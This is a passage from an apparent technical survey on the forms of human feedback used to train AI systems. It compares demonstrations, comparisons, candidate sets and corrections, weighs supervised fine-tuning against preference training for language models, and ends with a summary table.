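The experiment is less useful for deciding what to ask of a person. Few people could state the average reward for 10,000 groups of situations, and 10,000 demonstrations contain up to 500,000 expert actions. Its design also avoided problems described above. The demonstrations started from situations that partly trained students had reached, so they showed how to recover. The comparisons covered behaviour from beginner to expert, so the reward model had good examples to learn from.

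Metz and colleagues also turned each demonstration into a comparison with random behaviour. This conversion tests how useful demonstrations are as evidence about a reward, but it discards much of what a student could learn by copying them.

Combining all six reward models had mixed results. Averaging them matched the best single form of feedback for HalfCheetah, but for Walker2d it did no better than the single forms did on average. An earlier HalfCheetah trial worked better when the researchers left out corrections, the weakest form there, so adding more kinds of feedback can make a student worse.

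The most direct evidence on candidate sets comes from Song and colleagues' robot-arm experiment, in which listing acceptable actions took less robot time than giving extra demonstrations but more human time.

### Written answers or preferences for language models

For a language model, a demonstration is an answer written by a person. Developers call training on such answers supervised fine-tuning. The loss for an answer y is:

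loss = −log π(y) = −sum of log π(next token | text so far)

In a demonstration, each token has its own target, so there is no credit assignment problem. If the model already gives each token in a 300-token demonstration a probability of 0.9, the demonstration contains about 46 bits that the model couldn't predict, compared with at most one bit in a pairwise preference. But many of those 46 bits reflect the writer's choice of words, whereas the preference is about quality.

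Training on written answers can also cause drift, because the model always continues text that a person wrote during supervised training but continues its own text in use. Preferences between the model's own answers cover the kind of text it produces, including its mistakes.

The two methods also differ in how good they can make a model. Training a model to reproduce written answers doesn't directly reward it for improving on the writers, whereas training on preferences can improve it by making its own best answers more frequent. Suppose the quality of the model's answers follows a bell curve, and a skilled writer is one standard deviation above its average. The best of ten answers is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a reader who picks it has usually found a better answer than the writer's. If the writer is four standard deviations above the average, only about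 one answer in 32,000 is as good as hers, so writing answers is the more practical way to teach the model.

This suggests using written answers for abilities the model lacks and preferences for abilities it shows inconsistently. That fits both the point in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* about good answers missing from the comparisons and the slow gains Aouad and colleagues found from selecting among existing answers.

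Comparisons and demonstrations can work together. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, training the model to reproduce the preferred answers, as well as to rank them above the alternatives, prevented the fall in refusals. But none of the language-model experiments described here gave people equal time to write answers and to compare them, so they don't show which is the better use of people's time.

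### The forms side by side

The table lists what each form requires and how it typically fails.

| Form | Requirements | What one answer provides | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A teacher who can perform the task or name the exact action | An action for every step shown | Drift into situations never shown; copied mistakes |
| Comparison of trajectories | Two behaviours that differ in quality | At most one bit about the whole pair | No good option to choose; rare dangers missing from the pairs; unclear credit |
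| Comparison of single actions | A teacher who can foresee the consequences | At most one bit about a known step | Many questions in long tasks; missed plans that need several changes |
| Candidate set, one action right | The right action on the list, and wrong ones that vary between lists | Unlisted actions ruled out | A wrong action that always appears with the right one; a missing right action |
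| Candidate set, every action right | Someone to check the suggestions | Several targets for one situation | Bad suggestions that nobody removes; a compromise between separate actions |
| Relative correction | An action to correct, and a rough idea of the teacher's accuracy | A direction, which can define a region of better actions | A region that excludes the right action or includes too many bad ones |
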